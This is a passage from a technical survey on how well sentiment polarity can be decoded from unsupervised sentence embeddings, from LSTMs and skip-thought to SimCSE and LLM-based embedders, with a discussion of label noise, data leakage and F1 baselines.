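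Radford and colleagues found that the probes relied especially heavily on one unit. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, the distribution of this unit's final values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. As the network read through a review, the unit's value rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage. They could also change the tone of generated reviews by fixing the unit's value. A later section discusses this kind of intervention.

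They left open why sentiment ended up in a single unit. One possibility they raised is that LSTM gates act on each coordinate separately, which may lead the network to keep a concept on one coordinate instead of spreading it across many.

They also concluded that almost all of the model's sentiment information was in that one number, but here the evidence is weaker. A gap of 0.58 points shows that the other 4,095 units add little once the probe has the sentiment unit. It doesn't show that they contain little. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training probes on the same network with the unit deleted, and with nothing but the unit:

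| Input to the probe | SST-2 | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Deleting the sentiment unit lowered scores by at most 0.7 points. Using it alone lowered them by about 3 points on the three sentence datasets, a larger drop than on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues had tested it. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment unit on SST-2. The network therefore encodes polarity redundantly across many units, and the sentiment unit is only the most compact encoding. They found a similar unit, with the opposite sign, after training their own network, so the original was not an accident of one training run.

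Donnelly and Roegiest also tested the bias towards recent words. They compared the final state with the average of the states over the whole text, then appended "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to every test example without retraining the probe. With "Wonderful" at the end, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.8% to 52.2% using the final state but rose from 88.0% to 89.1% using the average. One extra word hardly mattered on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long, but ten extra words lowered the final state's accuracy to 50.3%. The test is a little unfair, since adding "Terrible" to a kind review arguably does change its polarity. Still, a drop to about chance means that the last word could override nearly everything before it. On unaltered text, the final state was 2 to 5 points more accurate for sentences, while the average was half a point more accurate on IMDB.

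### Transformers: which token and which layer

Most current language models are transformers, which have no running state. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each token's vector, partly by attention, which draws in information from the vectors of other tokens. A sentence of $T$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers therefore produces $T\times L$ vectors, and whoever wants a single sentence vector has to decide which of them to use. The two usual choices at layer $l$ are

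$$\mathbf{s}_{\text{last}}=\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_T\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf{s}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}^{(l)}_t.$$

In models that generate text from left to right, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. BERT, an influential 2018 model, lets tokens draw on both sides and adds a special token at the start to represent the whole text. That token's vector worked poorly as a sentence embedding, and Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, describe how researchers turned to averaging token vectors instead, first over the last layer and later over the first and last layers together. Another method puts the sentence in a template with a blank for its meaning and uses the vector at the blank.

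Averaging is less crude in these models than with static word vectors. A linear probe's score is still an average of token scores, but each token's score depends on its context, so "good" can lower a film review's score when "not" comes before it.

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* is the most thorough comparison of these choices for sentiment. It covers three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, every layer, twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of pooling the tokens: the last token, the mean, the coordinate-wise maximum and minimum, the mean, maximum and minimum joined end to end, and a weighted mean. The table shows the best accuracy with the last token and the best accuracy with any pooling method. Rotten Tomatoes contains the same kind of review sentences as MR.

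| Model | SST-2: last / best | IMDB: last / best | Rotten Tomatoes: last / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 93.5 / 94.5 | 90.1 / 94.0 | 87.9 / 89.4 |
| Llama 3B | 95.2 / 95.9 | 91.8 / 95.2 | 89.5 / 90.9 |
| Llama 8B | 95.3 / 96.1 | 92.7 / 95.8 | 91.8 / 92.0 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the highest test score among many combinations, from a single seed. For the 8B model, the full grid of 32 layers, twelve classifiers and six poolings has 2,304 combinations. The "best" column was also chosen from six times as many combinations as the "last" column. On SST-2, with 1,821 test sentences, the standard error is about half a point, so a lead of 0.7 could easily be luck. IMDB has 7,000 test reviews, so its gaps of 3 to 4 points are too large to be luck. IMDB also has the longest texts of the three datasets, so the last token seems to lose more information when the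 text is longer.

The paper's main finding, that the middle layers are best for polarity, holds for the last token, where the best layers of the 8B model were 11 and 14. It is much less clear with pooling. On SST-2, the 8B model's top score came from layer 3, which beat layer 14, the runner-up, by one test sentence. A plausible reason is that early layers already have information about each word at that word's own position, which pooling collects directly, while the last token has to receive it through attention over several layers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) supports the part about the last token. It describes attention components that read sentiment from the emotive phrases themselves and partly different ones that read it from "summarization points", later tokens where the model has gathered it.

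In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give a cleaner curve over depth, using three newer models and only the last token. They cut 2,000 Yelp reviews to their first 120 words, computed linear probes from half of them and tested the probes on the other half. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

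| Share of layers passed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.915 | 0.880 | 0.831 |
| 1/4 | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| 3/8 | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.975 |
| 1/2 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| 3/4 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| 7/8 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.967 |

Polarity becomes much easier to decode over the first third of the network. From three-eighths of the depth onwards, the choice of layer hardly matters, because each model stays within 0.02 of its best value. The mild decline near the top may occur because the last layers are used to predict the next token, though the experiment doesn't test that.

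Sadeghi and Becker also compared the last token with the mean at one layer near the middle. The mean was ahead by 0.006 to 0.015 in all three models, but none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two studies therefore agree that averaging does no harm for sentiment and may help. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that averaging lowered the score in all three models. They suggest that averaging suits sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review.

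A researcher can also choose the layer without using sentiment scores. Khan and colleagues computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models. They then picked the layer where these directions best separated the emotions in held-out examples from the same dataset and in a second dataset. They chose layers 14 and 18, roughly halfway up the models. They averaged the token vectors at the chosen layer and gave a logistic regression only eight numbers per tweet, one for each emotion. The regression classified 88.7% of positive and negative tweets correctly with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 90.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model, and probes on the full vectors were more accurate.

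Few of these transformers are strictly unsupervised, because developers tuned nearly all of them to follow instructions, using examples or ratings from people. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* checks how much this matters by comparing the 1B model before and after tuning. The tuned version scored 1.4 points higher on SST-2, 0.3 higher on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.5 lower on IMDB, so most of the polarity information was evidently present before tuning.

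### Training text or architecture?

Radford and colleagues' network beat the best version of skip-thought in their comparison by 7.4 points on MR and 8.3 on CR. They attribute much of the gap to the training text. Skip-thought learned from novels, most commonly romance and fantasy, and they think it unrealistic to expect such a model to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. But the two encoders also differ in architecture and training objective, so the scores alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the training text.

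The gains were uneven across tasks, which suggests that the architecture was not responsible for them. The largest was on CR, whose sentences come from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with the training reviews. The network was only 0.9 points ahead at separating subjective from objective sentences, and it was clearly behind at judging how related two image captions are. It was 0.8 points behind on MPQA, which also tests polarity, but in short phrases from news articles. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, the probe levelled off after about ten labelled examples and finished at 95.2%, slightly below a linear classifier that used counts of short word sequences (95.6%). Radford and colleagues point out that product reviews contain little about hospitality or atmosphere.

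In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) trained an mLSTM and a transformer on the same Amazon reviews, which they preferred to a corpus of books for their emotional content. On SST-2 the transformer scored 90.9% and the mLSTM 90.4%. A larger mLSTM from earlier work had scored 93.8%, so size mattered more here than the type of network. The difference between the two networks was much bigger on a harder task, labelling tweets with eight emotions, where the transformer's average F1 was 0.61 and the mLSTM's 0.44. Kant and colleagues fine-tuned both networks on the labels, so these scores don't measure how much a classifier could decode from their frozen vectors.

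Later models show that a corpus of reviews isn't necessary. The untuned 1B Llama, trained on general text, reached 93.1% on SST-2, ahead of the 91.8% from Radford and colleagues' review-trained model. The Llama model also has over ten times as many parameters, and its training text probably includes many reviews, perhaps even some of the test sentences. None of these studies trained one copy of a network on reviews and another on an equal amount of other text, which would separate the two explanations.

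## Training objectives that look beyond the sentence

Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next byte, and its sentence vector was a by-product. Other researchers train the sentence vector directly, to predict the words of its own sentence or neighbouring ones, or to match a second encoding of the same text. None of these objectives uses polarity labels, so whether a probe can decode polarity from the vector depends partly on how useful polarity was for the prediction or the match.

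### Paragraph Vector

Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, gave every text in the training corpus its own vector and trained these vectors together with the word vectors. Their method, Paragraph Vector, has two forms.

The distributed bag of words (PV-DBOW) is skip-gram with a text in place of the centre word. The text's vector $\mathbf{s}$ predicts words sampled from that text:

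$$P(x\mid\mathbf{s})=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_x\cdot\mathbf{s})}{\sum_{x'}\exp(\mathbf{u}_{x'}\cdot\mathbf{s})}$$

The distributed memory form (PV-DM) concatenates $\mathbf{s}$ with the vectors of the preceding few words and predicts the next word. After "the soup was", the word vectors narrow the options, and $\mathbf{s}$ can add information they lack, such as the reviewer's tendency to complain.

A new sentence has no vector yet, and Paragraph Vector has no function that computes one. Someone has to fit it:

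1. Freeze the word vectors and the prediction weights.
2. Give the new sentence a fresh vector.
3. Adjust that vector by gradient descent until it predicts the sentence's words well.
4. Pass the result to the probe.

This is slow. Le and Mikolov needed about 30 minutes for 25,000 film reviews on a 16-core machine.

It is also closer to adding word vectors than it looks. If PV-DBOW starts from $\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{0}$, every word in the vocabulary is equally probable, and one gradient step of size $\eta$ over the sentence's $N$ words gives

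$$\mathbf{s}=\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{u}_{x_i}-N\,\bar{\mathbf{u}}\Big),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the average of $\mathbf{u}_x$ over the vocabulary. That is a sum of word vectors with a constant taken off each. Later steps change the details, but there is no obvious reason why the result should hold more polarity than a plain sum.

The objective rewards encoding polarity when polarity helps predict many words. This happens in long reviews, where one attitude affects a couple of hundred words, and when the training texts are reviews, which differ largely in attitude. Le and Mikolov had both advantages on IMDB. They trained the vectors on 75,000 of its reviews without labels, concatenated a 400-dimensional vector from each form, and reached 92.6% accuracy with a small MLP. On SST-2 they reached 87.8%, against 80.1% for averaged word vectors, though their classifier also learned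 from the dataset's labelled phrases.

Later results were much worse. Kiros and colleagues list 74.8% for Paragraph Vector on MR, and Hill and colleagues got 60.2% with PV-DBOW and 61.5% with PV-DM, where guessing gives 50%. Hill and colleagues trained on novels and treated each sentence as a separate text. They had to store a vector for each of 70 million sentences, which takes 56 gigabytes at 200 coordinates each, so the vectors had to be short and PV-DM had to average its inputs instead of joining them. They also made only one pass through the corpus. Its sentences have about 13 words on average, so each vector probably got little more than a dozen updates. The low scores may be due more to these conditions than to the objective.

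### Skip-thought

Skip-thought applies the idea of skip-gram to whole sentences: a sentence predicts its neighbours. A GRU reads sentence $S_i$, and its final state is the sentence vector $\mathbf{s}_i$. Two decoders then generate the previous sentence and the next one, word by word, with $\mathbf{s}_i$ as an extra input at every step. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{x_t\in S_{i-1}}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\mathbf{s}_i)-\sum_{x_t\in S_{i+1}}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t},\mathbf{s}_i),$$

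where $x_{<t}$ stands for the earlier words of the sentence that the decoder is generating. After training, only the encoder is needed.

Kiros and colleagues trained one encoder that reads left to right and outputs 2,400 numbers, and another that reads in both directions and outputs 1,200 numbers for each. The first scored 75.5% on MR and the second 73.9%. Joining their outputs into a 4,800-dimensional vector gave the 76.5% that most later papers quote. The encoders had a vocabulary of only 20,000 words, so Kiros and colleagues fitted a linear map from pre-trained CBOW vectors to the encoder's own word vectors and used it to add about 900,000 more words. The vector for a rare word such as "lugubrious" may therefore come from word vectors trained on quite different text.

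How much does this objective reward polarity? Suppose that positive and negative sentences are equally common, that neighbours share a polarity with probability $q$, and that a sentence's polarity helps to predict its neighbour only by hinting at the neighbour's polarity. Storing it then lowers the loss by at most

$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits per neighbour. If neighbours agree 70% of the time, that is 0.12 bits, and if they agree 90% of the time, 0.53 bits. Reconstructing the soup sentence in the previous section was worth a full bit.

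Skip-thought did better on sentiment than the autoencoder, although by that reasoning an autoencoder should preserve polarity better. One likely reason is that skip-thought's training still rewards keeping polarity a little, and a vector with 4,800 coordinates has room for information that is only slightly useful. Another is that skip-thought doesn't have to keep the exact words. "The soup was dreadful" and "the soup was awful" lead to much the same next sentence, so the encoder can give them similar vectors, whereas an autoencoder has to distinguish them. A probe trained on a few thousand labelled sentences can learn sentiment more easily if negative wordings are already close together. The nearest neighbours that Hill and colleagues looked up fit this explanation. For encoders trained on a sentence's own words, the closest sentences tended to repeat many of those words, while skip-thought's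 neighbours shared a general idea or function, often with hardly any words in common.

### FastSent

Skip-thought took two weeks to train, and Hill and colleagues designed FastSent to learn from the same neighbours in about two hours. It has no recurrent network. The sentence vector is a sum of word vectors, and it predicts the words of both neighbours without regard to their order:

$$\mathbf{s}_i=\sum_{x\in S_i}\mathbf{v}_x,\qquad L=-\sum_{x\in S_{i-1}\cup S_{i+1}}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_{x'})}$$

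As with skip-gram, each word has one vector ($\mathbf{v}_x$) for when it appears in the sentence being encoded and another ($\mathbf{u}_x$) for when it is being predicted. A variant called FastSent+AE also predicts the encoded sentence's own words.

Because a FastSent sentence vector is a sum of word vectors, a linear probe on it is again a sentiment lexicon, and only the source of the word vectors has changed. Skip-gram learns from words a few places away, and "good" and "bad" tend to appear near the same words. FastSent learns from the next sentence, and "We ordered a second bowl" follows more naturally from good soup than from bad. But the next sentence is probably about soup whether the soup was good or bad, so encoding topic still helps prediction more reliably than encoding sentiment.

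The scores don't show which effect is stronger. FastSent scored 2.8 points lower than summed skip-gram vectors on MR (film reviews) but 1.1 points higher on CR (product reviews). Training it to also predict the input sentence's own words raised its MR score by 1.0 point and lowered its CR score by 1.7.

### The 2016 comparison

Hill and colleagues trained most of these encoders on the same 70 million sentences from novels, then trained a logistic regression on each encoder's frozen vectors. This was the standard comparison of unsupervised objectives for years.

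| Encoder | What it learns to predict | Vector size | MR | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-thought | Neighbouring sentences, in order | 4,800 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Denoising autoencoder, pre-trained word vectors | The undamaged sentence | 2,400 | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| Word counts | Nothing | 200,000 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| Added skip-gram vectors | Nearby words | 500 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| Plain autoencoder, pre-trained word vectors | The sentence itself | 2,400 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
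| FastSent+AE | Words of the sentence and its neighbours | 100 | 71.8 | 76.7 |
| FastSent | Words of the neighbours | 100 | 70.8 | 78.4 |
| Denoising autoencoder | The undamaged sentence | 2,400 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
| Plain autoencoder | The sentence itself | 2,400 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DM | The next word | 100 or 200 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| Paragraph Vector, PV-DBOW | Words of the sentence | 100 or 200 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

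(The paper gives two different sizes for Paragraph Vector. It states the 500 for CBOW, and skip-gram presumably had the same.)

Changing the word vectors improved the autoencoder more than most changes of objective did. Fixed, pre-trained word vectors raised the denoising autoencoder's score on MR by 7.0 points and the plain autoencoder's by 10.6. With them, the denoising autoencoder scored only 1.9 points below skip-thought. Damaging the input raised the score by 5.0 points when the autoencoder learned its own word vectors, but by only 1.4 when the vectors were pre-trained. Hill and colleagues also tested an encoder that learns to turn a dictionary definition into the vector of the word it defines, and pre-trained input vectors raised its score by 5.4 points.

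This fits the earlier evidence that a probe on MR relies mostly on the polarity of individual words. An autoencoder that starts with random 100-dimensional word vectors and reads the novels once has little chance to learn that "shallow" and "tedious" are similar. Pre-trained vectors encode that similarity from the start. They may also carry other information from the text they were trained on, so some of the gain could come from the extra training data.

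I think the translation encoders in the same study are the most instructive failures, though they aren't unsupervised because they learned from human translations.

The translation encoders have the same architecture as skip-thought, and they have to preserve polarity, because a translation that turns "good" into "bad" is wrong. Yet they scored only 64.7% (into French) and 61.0% (into German) on MR. Their training text also differed from skip-thought's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, but it suggests that an objective can require polarity without making it easy for a linear probe to decode.

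Apart from the word counts, the vector sizes differ by a factor of up to 48, which alone can change the results in such a table. Ponti and colleagues later retrained FastSent and Paragraph Vector at 300 dimensions but kept the autoencoder at 2,400.

### Contrastive training

Generating neighbouring sentences word by word takes a lot of computation. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius describe how QuickThoughts, a successor to skip-thought, turned the task into multiple choice, in which the model encodes several candidate sentences and picks the real neighbour. This contrastive training pulls the vectors of a matching pair together and pushes those of other pairs apart.

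Skip-thought loses nothing by storing a polarity that the next sentence doesn't share, because its decoder can ignore any coordinate that doesn't help prediction. When two vectors have to match, every difference between them counts. If polarity makes up a tenth of each vector's squared length, two neighbouring sentences that differ only in having opposite polarity have a cosine similarity of 0.8 instead of 1. Contrastive losses usually divide the similarity by a small number, the temperature, before exponentiating it. At a temperature of 0.05, the drop from 1 to 0.8 makes the true match's exponentiated score $e^{4}\approx 55$ times lower. If neighbouring sentences often differ in polarity, the loss therefore favours shrinking that part of the vector.

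Any method that pairs passages because they share a topic or a document risks giving similar embeddings to passages with opposite sentiment. DeCLUTR, for instance, pairs overlapping or adjacent passages from the same document. If a review praised the acting and then attacked the plot, DeCLUTR would make the embeddings of those two passages more similar.

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, avoided the problem by pairing each sentence with itself. Unsupervised SimCSE starts from a pre-trained transformer such as BERT and works like this:

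1. Take a batch of 64 random sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Encode each sentence twice with dropout on, which sets a random 10% of the values inside the network to zero. The two vectors, $\mathbf{s}_i$ and $\mathbf{s}'_i$, come out slightly different.
3. Train the network to pick out each sentence's second vector from those of the whole batch:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{64}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}'_j)/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

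The dropout noise is essential. When Gao and colleagues used the same dropout pattern for both encodings of a sentence, the correlation with human ratings of relatedness fell from 82.5 to 43.6 on their development set. Pairing each sentence with the next one instead of with itself gave a correlation of 67.1.

SimCSE's objective never penalizes an embedding for storing polarity, because both encodings of a sentence have the same polarity, but it seldom rewards doing so either. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.95 with its own second encoding and 0.2 with each of the other 63 sentences in the batch, the loss is about 0.00002, which leaves practically nothing to learn. If one of the 63 is replaced by the same sentence with its polarity reversed, at a similarity of 0.9, the loss rises to 0.31, and nearly all of the training signal goes into separating those two. SimCSE could therefore be very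 good at teaching polarity if such pairs appeared in the same batch, but they almost never do among 64 random sentences from an encyclopedia, so topic alone is enough to find the match.

The results look much as expected. The relatedness column shows the average correlation with human ratings over seven datasets, and the other two columns show probe accuracies. The relatedness figure for averaged BERT vectors comes from *DefSent* (Tsukagoshi, Sasano and Takeda, 2021), and the rest come from Gao and colleagues.

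| Encoder | Relatedness | MR | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 61.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Averaged BERT token vectors | 54.8 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| Unsupervised SimCSE on BERT | 76.3 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| SimCSE on BERT, trained on labelled sentence pairs | 81.6 | 82.7 | 87.3 |

SimCSE's contrastive training raised scores by more than 21 points on relatedness, but by only 2.5 on MR, 1.1 on SST-2 and 0.2 on CR. Most of the polarity that a probe can decode from SimCSE's vectors was evidently in BERT already. Gao and colleagues call the trend for unsupervised models on such tasks unclear, and argue that classification isn't the main purpose of sentence embeddings.

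Two of their variations help explain the small gains. Continuing BERT's original training, in which it fills in masked words, alongside the contrastive loss raised MR to 82.9% and SST-2 to 86.8%. The word-level objective thus added nearly as much on MR as the contrastive one had, and slightly more on SST-2. They also tried methods that only spread BERT's vectors more evenly through the space, which improve relatedness scores considerably but lowered the average over the classification tasks. The lack of improvement makes sense for at least one of these methods, whitening, because it is a linear transformation and a linear probe can already stretch or shrink any direction, so it has little to gain from whitened vectors.

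Dropout also lets the network partly solve the task by comparing lengths, because both encodings of a sentence come from text of the same length. *ESimCSE* (2021) repeats some words in one copy to remove this shortcut. This change targeted relatedness, and scores on classification tasks stayed about the same.

Other researchers deliberately add similar sentences with opposite meanings to the training data. The labelled pairs in the table's last row come from natural language inference, a task in which people write one sentence that follows from a given sentence and another that contradicts it. SimCSE treats the first as a match and the second as an especially important non-match, so it often has to separate sentences that make opposite claims about the same topic. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius describe a method that doesn't need these labels because it creates non-matches by negating sentences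 with grammatical rules. The method improved relatedness scores, but those scores don't show how it affected sentiment.

### Embedders built on large language models

Most recent unsupervised embedders adapt a large language model. LLM2Vec, from 2024, lets each token draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it, trains the model to fill in masked words, and then applies unsupervised SimCSE. Echo needs no training. It gives the model the text twice and averages the token vectors of the second copy, which can draw on the whole of the first. *Learning to Compress* (2025) trains the model to compress text, an objective more like the autoencoder's, using 32,000 samples from Wikipedia.

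BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, instead embed the answer the model would give to the text. They have a language model answer 160,000 unlabelled questions, and they encode the answers with LLM2Vec. Then they append ten new tokens to each question and train these tokens, together with two small output layers, so that their averaged output matches the encoded answer. A second loss penalizes errors when the language model reconstructs the answer from the same tokens. The language model stays frozen and doesn't have to write out the answer at test time.

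They compared several methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The classification column averages eight tasks, among them IMDB and the sentiment of tweets.

| Method | What the vector represents | Classification | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec | The text | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Echo | The text | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| LLM2Vec-Gen | The model's likely answer | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| InBedder | The start of the model's answer | 80.5 | 67.4 |
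| HyDE | The text and several written-out answers | 81.6 | 67.4 |

The average also covers tasks such as sorting banking queries, so it is only a rough guide to polarity. Still, the first two rows show the same pattern as BERT. LLM2Vec, which is trained contrastively, is almost 19 points ahead of Echo on relatedness and slightly behind on classification. The two methods also differ in other ways. With the smallest of the three Qwen3 models, LLM2Vec led by 21 points on relatedness and by less than one point on classification.

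The three methods that represent an answer all do better on classification, but they have an advantage that a probing study would try to avoid. For IMDB, the input to LLM2Vec-Gen begins with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review. The model's likely answer is then "positive" or "negative", and the probe may only have to detect an answer that the model has already produced. Such instructions are common, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) lists one for Amazon reviews that names both classes. A high score with an instruction like this shows that the model can judge sentiment when asked, but it is much weaker evidence that a general-purpose vector for the same sentence would have kept the sentiment.

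Classifiers score well on polarity alone even when the embeddings come from models trained without a sentence-level objective. The pooled Llama vectors in the previous section reached about 95% on SST-2, while unsupervised SimCSE on Gao and colleagues' largest model reached 88.6%. The Llama models are larger and the classifiers differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, but it gives no sign that a sentence-level objective is necessary for sentiment.

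### Which of these are unsupervised

Few current embedders meet the strict definition of unsupervised. InBedder is trained on questions paired with answers. Sentence-BERT, one of the most widely used embedders, is trained on about a million labelled inference pairs, and DefSent on dictionary definitions. LLM2Vec-Gen uses no labels of its own, but BehnamGhader and colleagues built it on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models, and that tuning may well have included sentiment classification examples. Even unsupervised SimCSE relies a little on human judgement, since Gao and colleagues used people's relatedness ratings to choose which checkpoint to keep.

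Training SimCSE on labelled inference pairs instead of raw Wikipedia sentences helped some models more than others, even though none of the labels were about sentiment. It raised MR accuracy by 1.5 points with BERT and by 5.4 points, from 82.7% to 88.1%, with the large version of RoBERTa, a retrained successor to BERT.

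## Choosing the labelled sentences, the score and the classifier

Before comparing encoders, a researcher has to choose labelled sentences, a score and a classifier. These choices don't alter the frozen vectors, so if encoder A beats encoder B under one set of choices and loses under another, the reversal comes from the change in test.

### What the labels measure

The cleanest label is a person's rating of the sentence by itself, which SST provides. Many datasets derive their labels from other information. *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual extension of MTEB, lists the tweets in its sentiment set as human-annotated but the IMDB labels as derived, because they come from reviewers' star ratings. MR gives each sentence the label of the review it comes from, so "The first half drags" would be labelled positive if it appeared in a favourable review. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How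 to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, had no sentiment dataset they could use for Georgian, so they collected 11,513 tweets and used the emojis as labels.

Wrong labels shrink the gaps between encoders. Suppose a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the encoders. A probe with true accuracy $a$ then appears to have accuracy

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a.$$

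If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a real gap of 5 points shows up as 4.

Sentence labels built from aspect labels have less random errors. Ponti and colleagues used customer reviews in eight languages, in which annotators had marked the attitude to each aspect a sentence mentions, such as the food or the service. They gave each sentence the majority class of its aspects. "The pasta was superb and the wine delicious, but the waiter threw our coats on the floor" has two positive aspects and one negative, so it counts as positive, though many readers would disagree. A linear probe on summed word vectors also takes something like a majority vote, so these labels may slightly favour such vectors over encoders that give more weight to the clause after "but". The size of the effect depends on how many sentences have mixed aspects, which is easy to count. Ties also need a rule, and the simplest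 is to drop tied sentences.

Ponti and colleagues dropped neutral sentences too. This makes the task cleaner but narrower, because a two-class probe has to label "The restaurant opens at noon" as either positive or negative. In Conneau and Kiela's tests, a linear probe on averaged GloVe vectors scored 80.3% on SST-2 but only 44.7% on SST-5, which keeps neutral sentences and separates mild opinions from strong ones. A high two-class score shows that a probe can tell praise from complaint when the sentence is already known to be one or the other.

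### Overlap between texts

An encoder may do badly on hotel reviews just because its training text rarely used words like "stuffy" and "poky" to describe rooms. Ponti and colleagues trained all their unsupervised encoders on Wikipedia and tested them on reviews and tweets, so the mismatch was the same for every encoder within a language. The mismatch can distort a comparison when the encoders were trained on different texts, as in the earlier comparison between Radford and colleagues' network and skip-thought. Retraining every encoder on the same text is the best remedy, but it takes a lot of compute. An easier check is to test the encoders on at least two domains and see whether their ranking holds.

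The probe also depends on the domain of its training sentences. A probe trained on film reviews may rely on "gripping", which doesn't signal praise in a shoe review. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports this kind of failure for probes that predict how well a language learner writes. When training and test sentences come from the same source, the score is therefore an upper estimate of how well the probe would do on other sources.

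SST's annotators rated the phrases inside each sentence as well as the whole, and its trees are binary, so a twelve-word sentence can yield 23 labelled pieces. This is why Conneau and Kiela list about 70,000 examples for SST-2, whereas *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* lists 6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences. The official split is safe because it separates whole sentences. But if someone pools all the pieces and splits them at random, nearly every test sentence will have fragments of itself in the training set, often with the same label. Cross-validation that treats phrases as independent examples causes the same leak between folds of the training set, which leads to too weak a penalty on the probe. The remedy is to assign each sentence to one side of the split first and keep its phrases with it. Sentences from the same review should also stay together, and exact duplicates must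 be removed.

### The score and its floor

Accuracy is easy to interpret when the classes are equal in size, but researchers often use weighted F1 when they aren't. Ponti and colleagues did so, and *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022) used it for grammatical features in 104 languages. For one class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of that class that the probe finds). Weighted F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores, weighting each by the size of its class.

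Weighted F1 doesn't protect against a probe that has learned nothing. Let the commoner class have share $p$ of the test set, and let the probe always answer with it. For that class, precision is $p$ and recall is 1, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot p\cdot 1}{p+1}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The probe never finds a member of the rarer class, so F1 for that class is 0. The weighted average is

$$p\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}+(1-p)\cdot 0=\frac{2p^2}{1+p}.$$

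At $p=0.7$ this is $0.98/1.7\approx0.576$. Macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, gives the same probe $p/(1+p)$.

| Share of commoner class | Accuracy, constant answer | Weighted F1, constant answer | Macro-F1, constant answer | Weighted F1, random answers in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.520 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.576 | 0.412 | 0.580 |
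| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.444 | 0.680 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.853 | 0.474 | 0.820 |

A weighted F1 of 0.72 is respectable on balanced classes, but when 80% of the sentences are positive, a classifier that labels every sentence positive already scores 0.71. Every table of probe scores should therefore include a row with this floor, $2p^2/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of the most common class in the test set. A study of several languages should compute the floor separately for each one.

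The last column shows that guessing without reading the sentence can score above the floor. Answering "positive" at random with probability $p$ gives an expected weighted F1 of about $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is higher than the floor when the classes are balanced. A score of 0.45 on balanced data is therefore above the floor but below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

AUROC avoids much of this, because a probe that gives every sentence the same score gets 0.5 whatever the class proportions are. But it measures only how well the probe ranks sentences, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect it.

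Without such reference points, authors can interpret scores very differently. Serikov and colleagues give an example from work on sentence length. One group found 69.5% to 96.2% accuracy with BERT and concluded only that the information was somehow there, while another found 38% to 51% with a recurrent encoder and called the performance solid.

### A baseline that counts words

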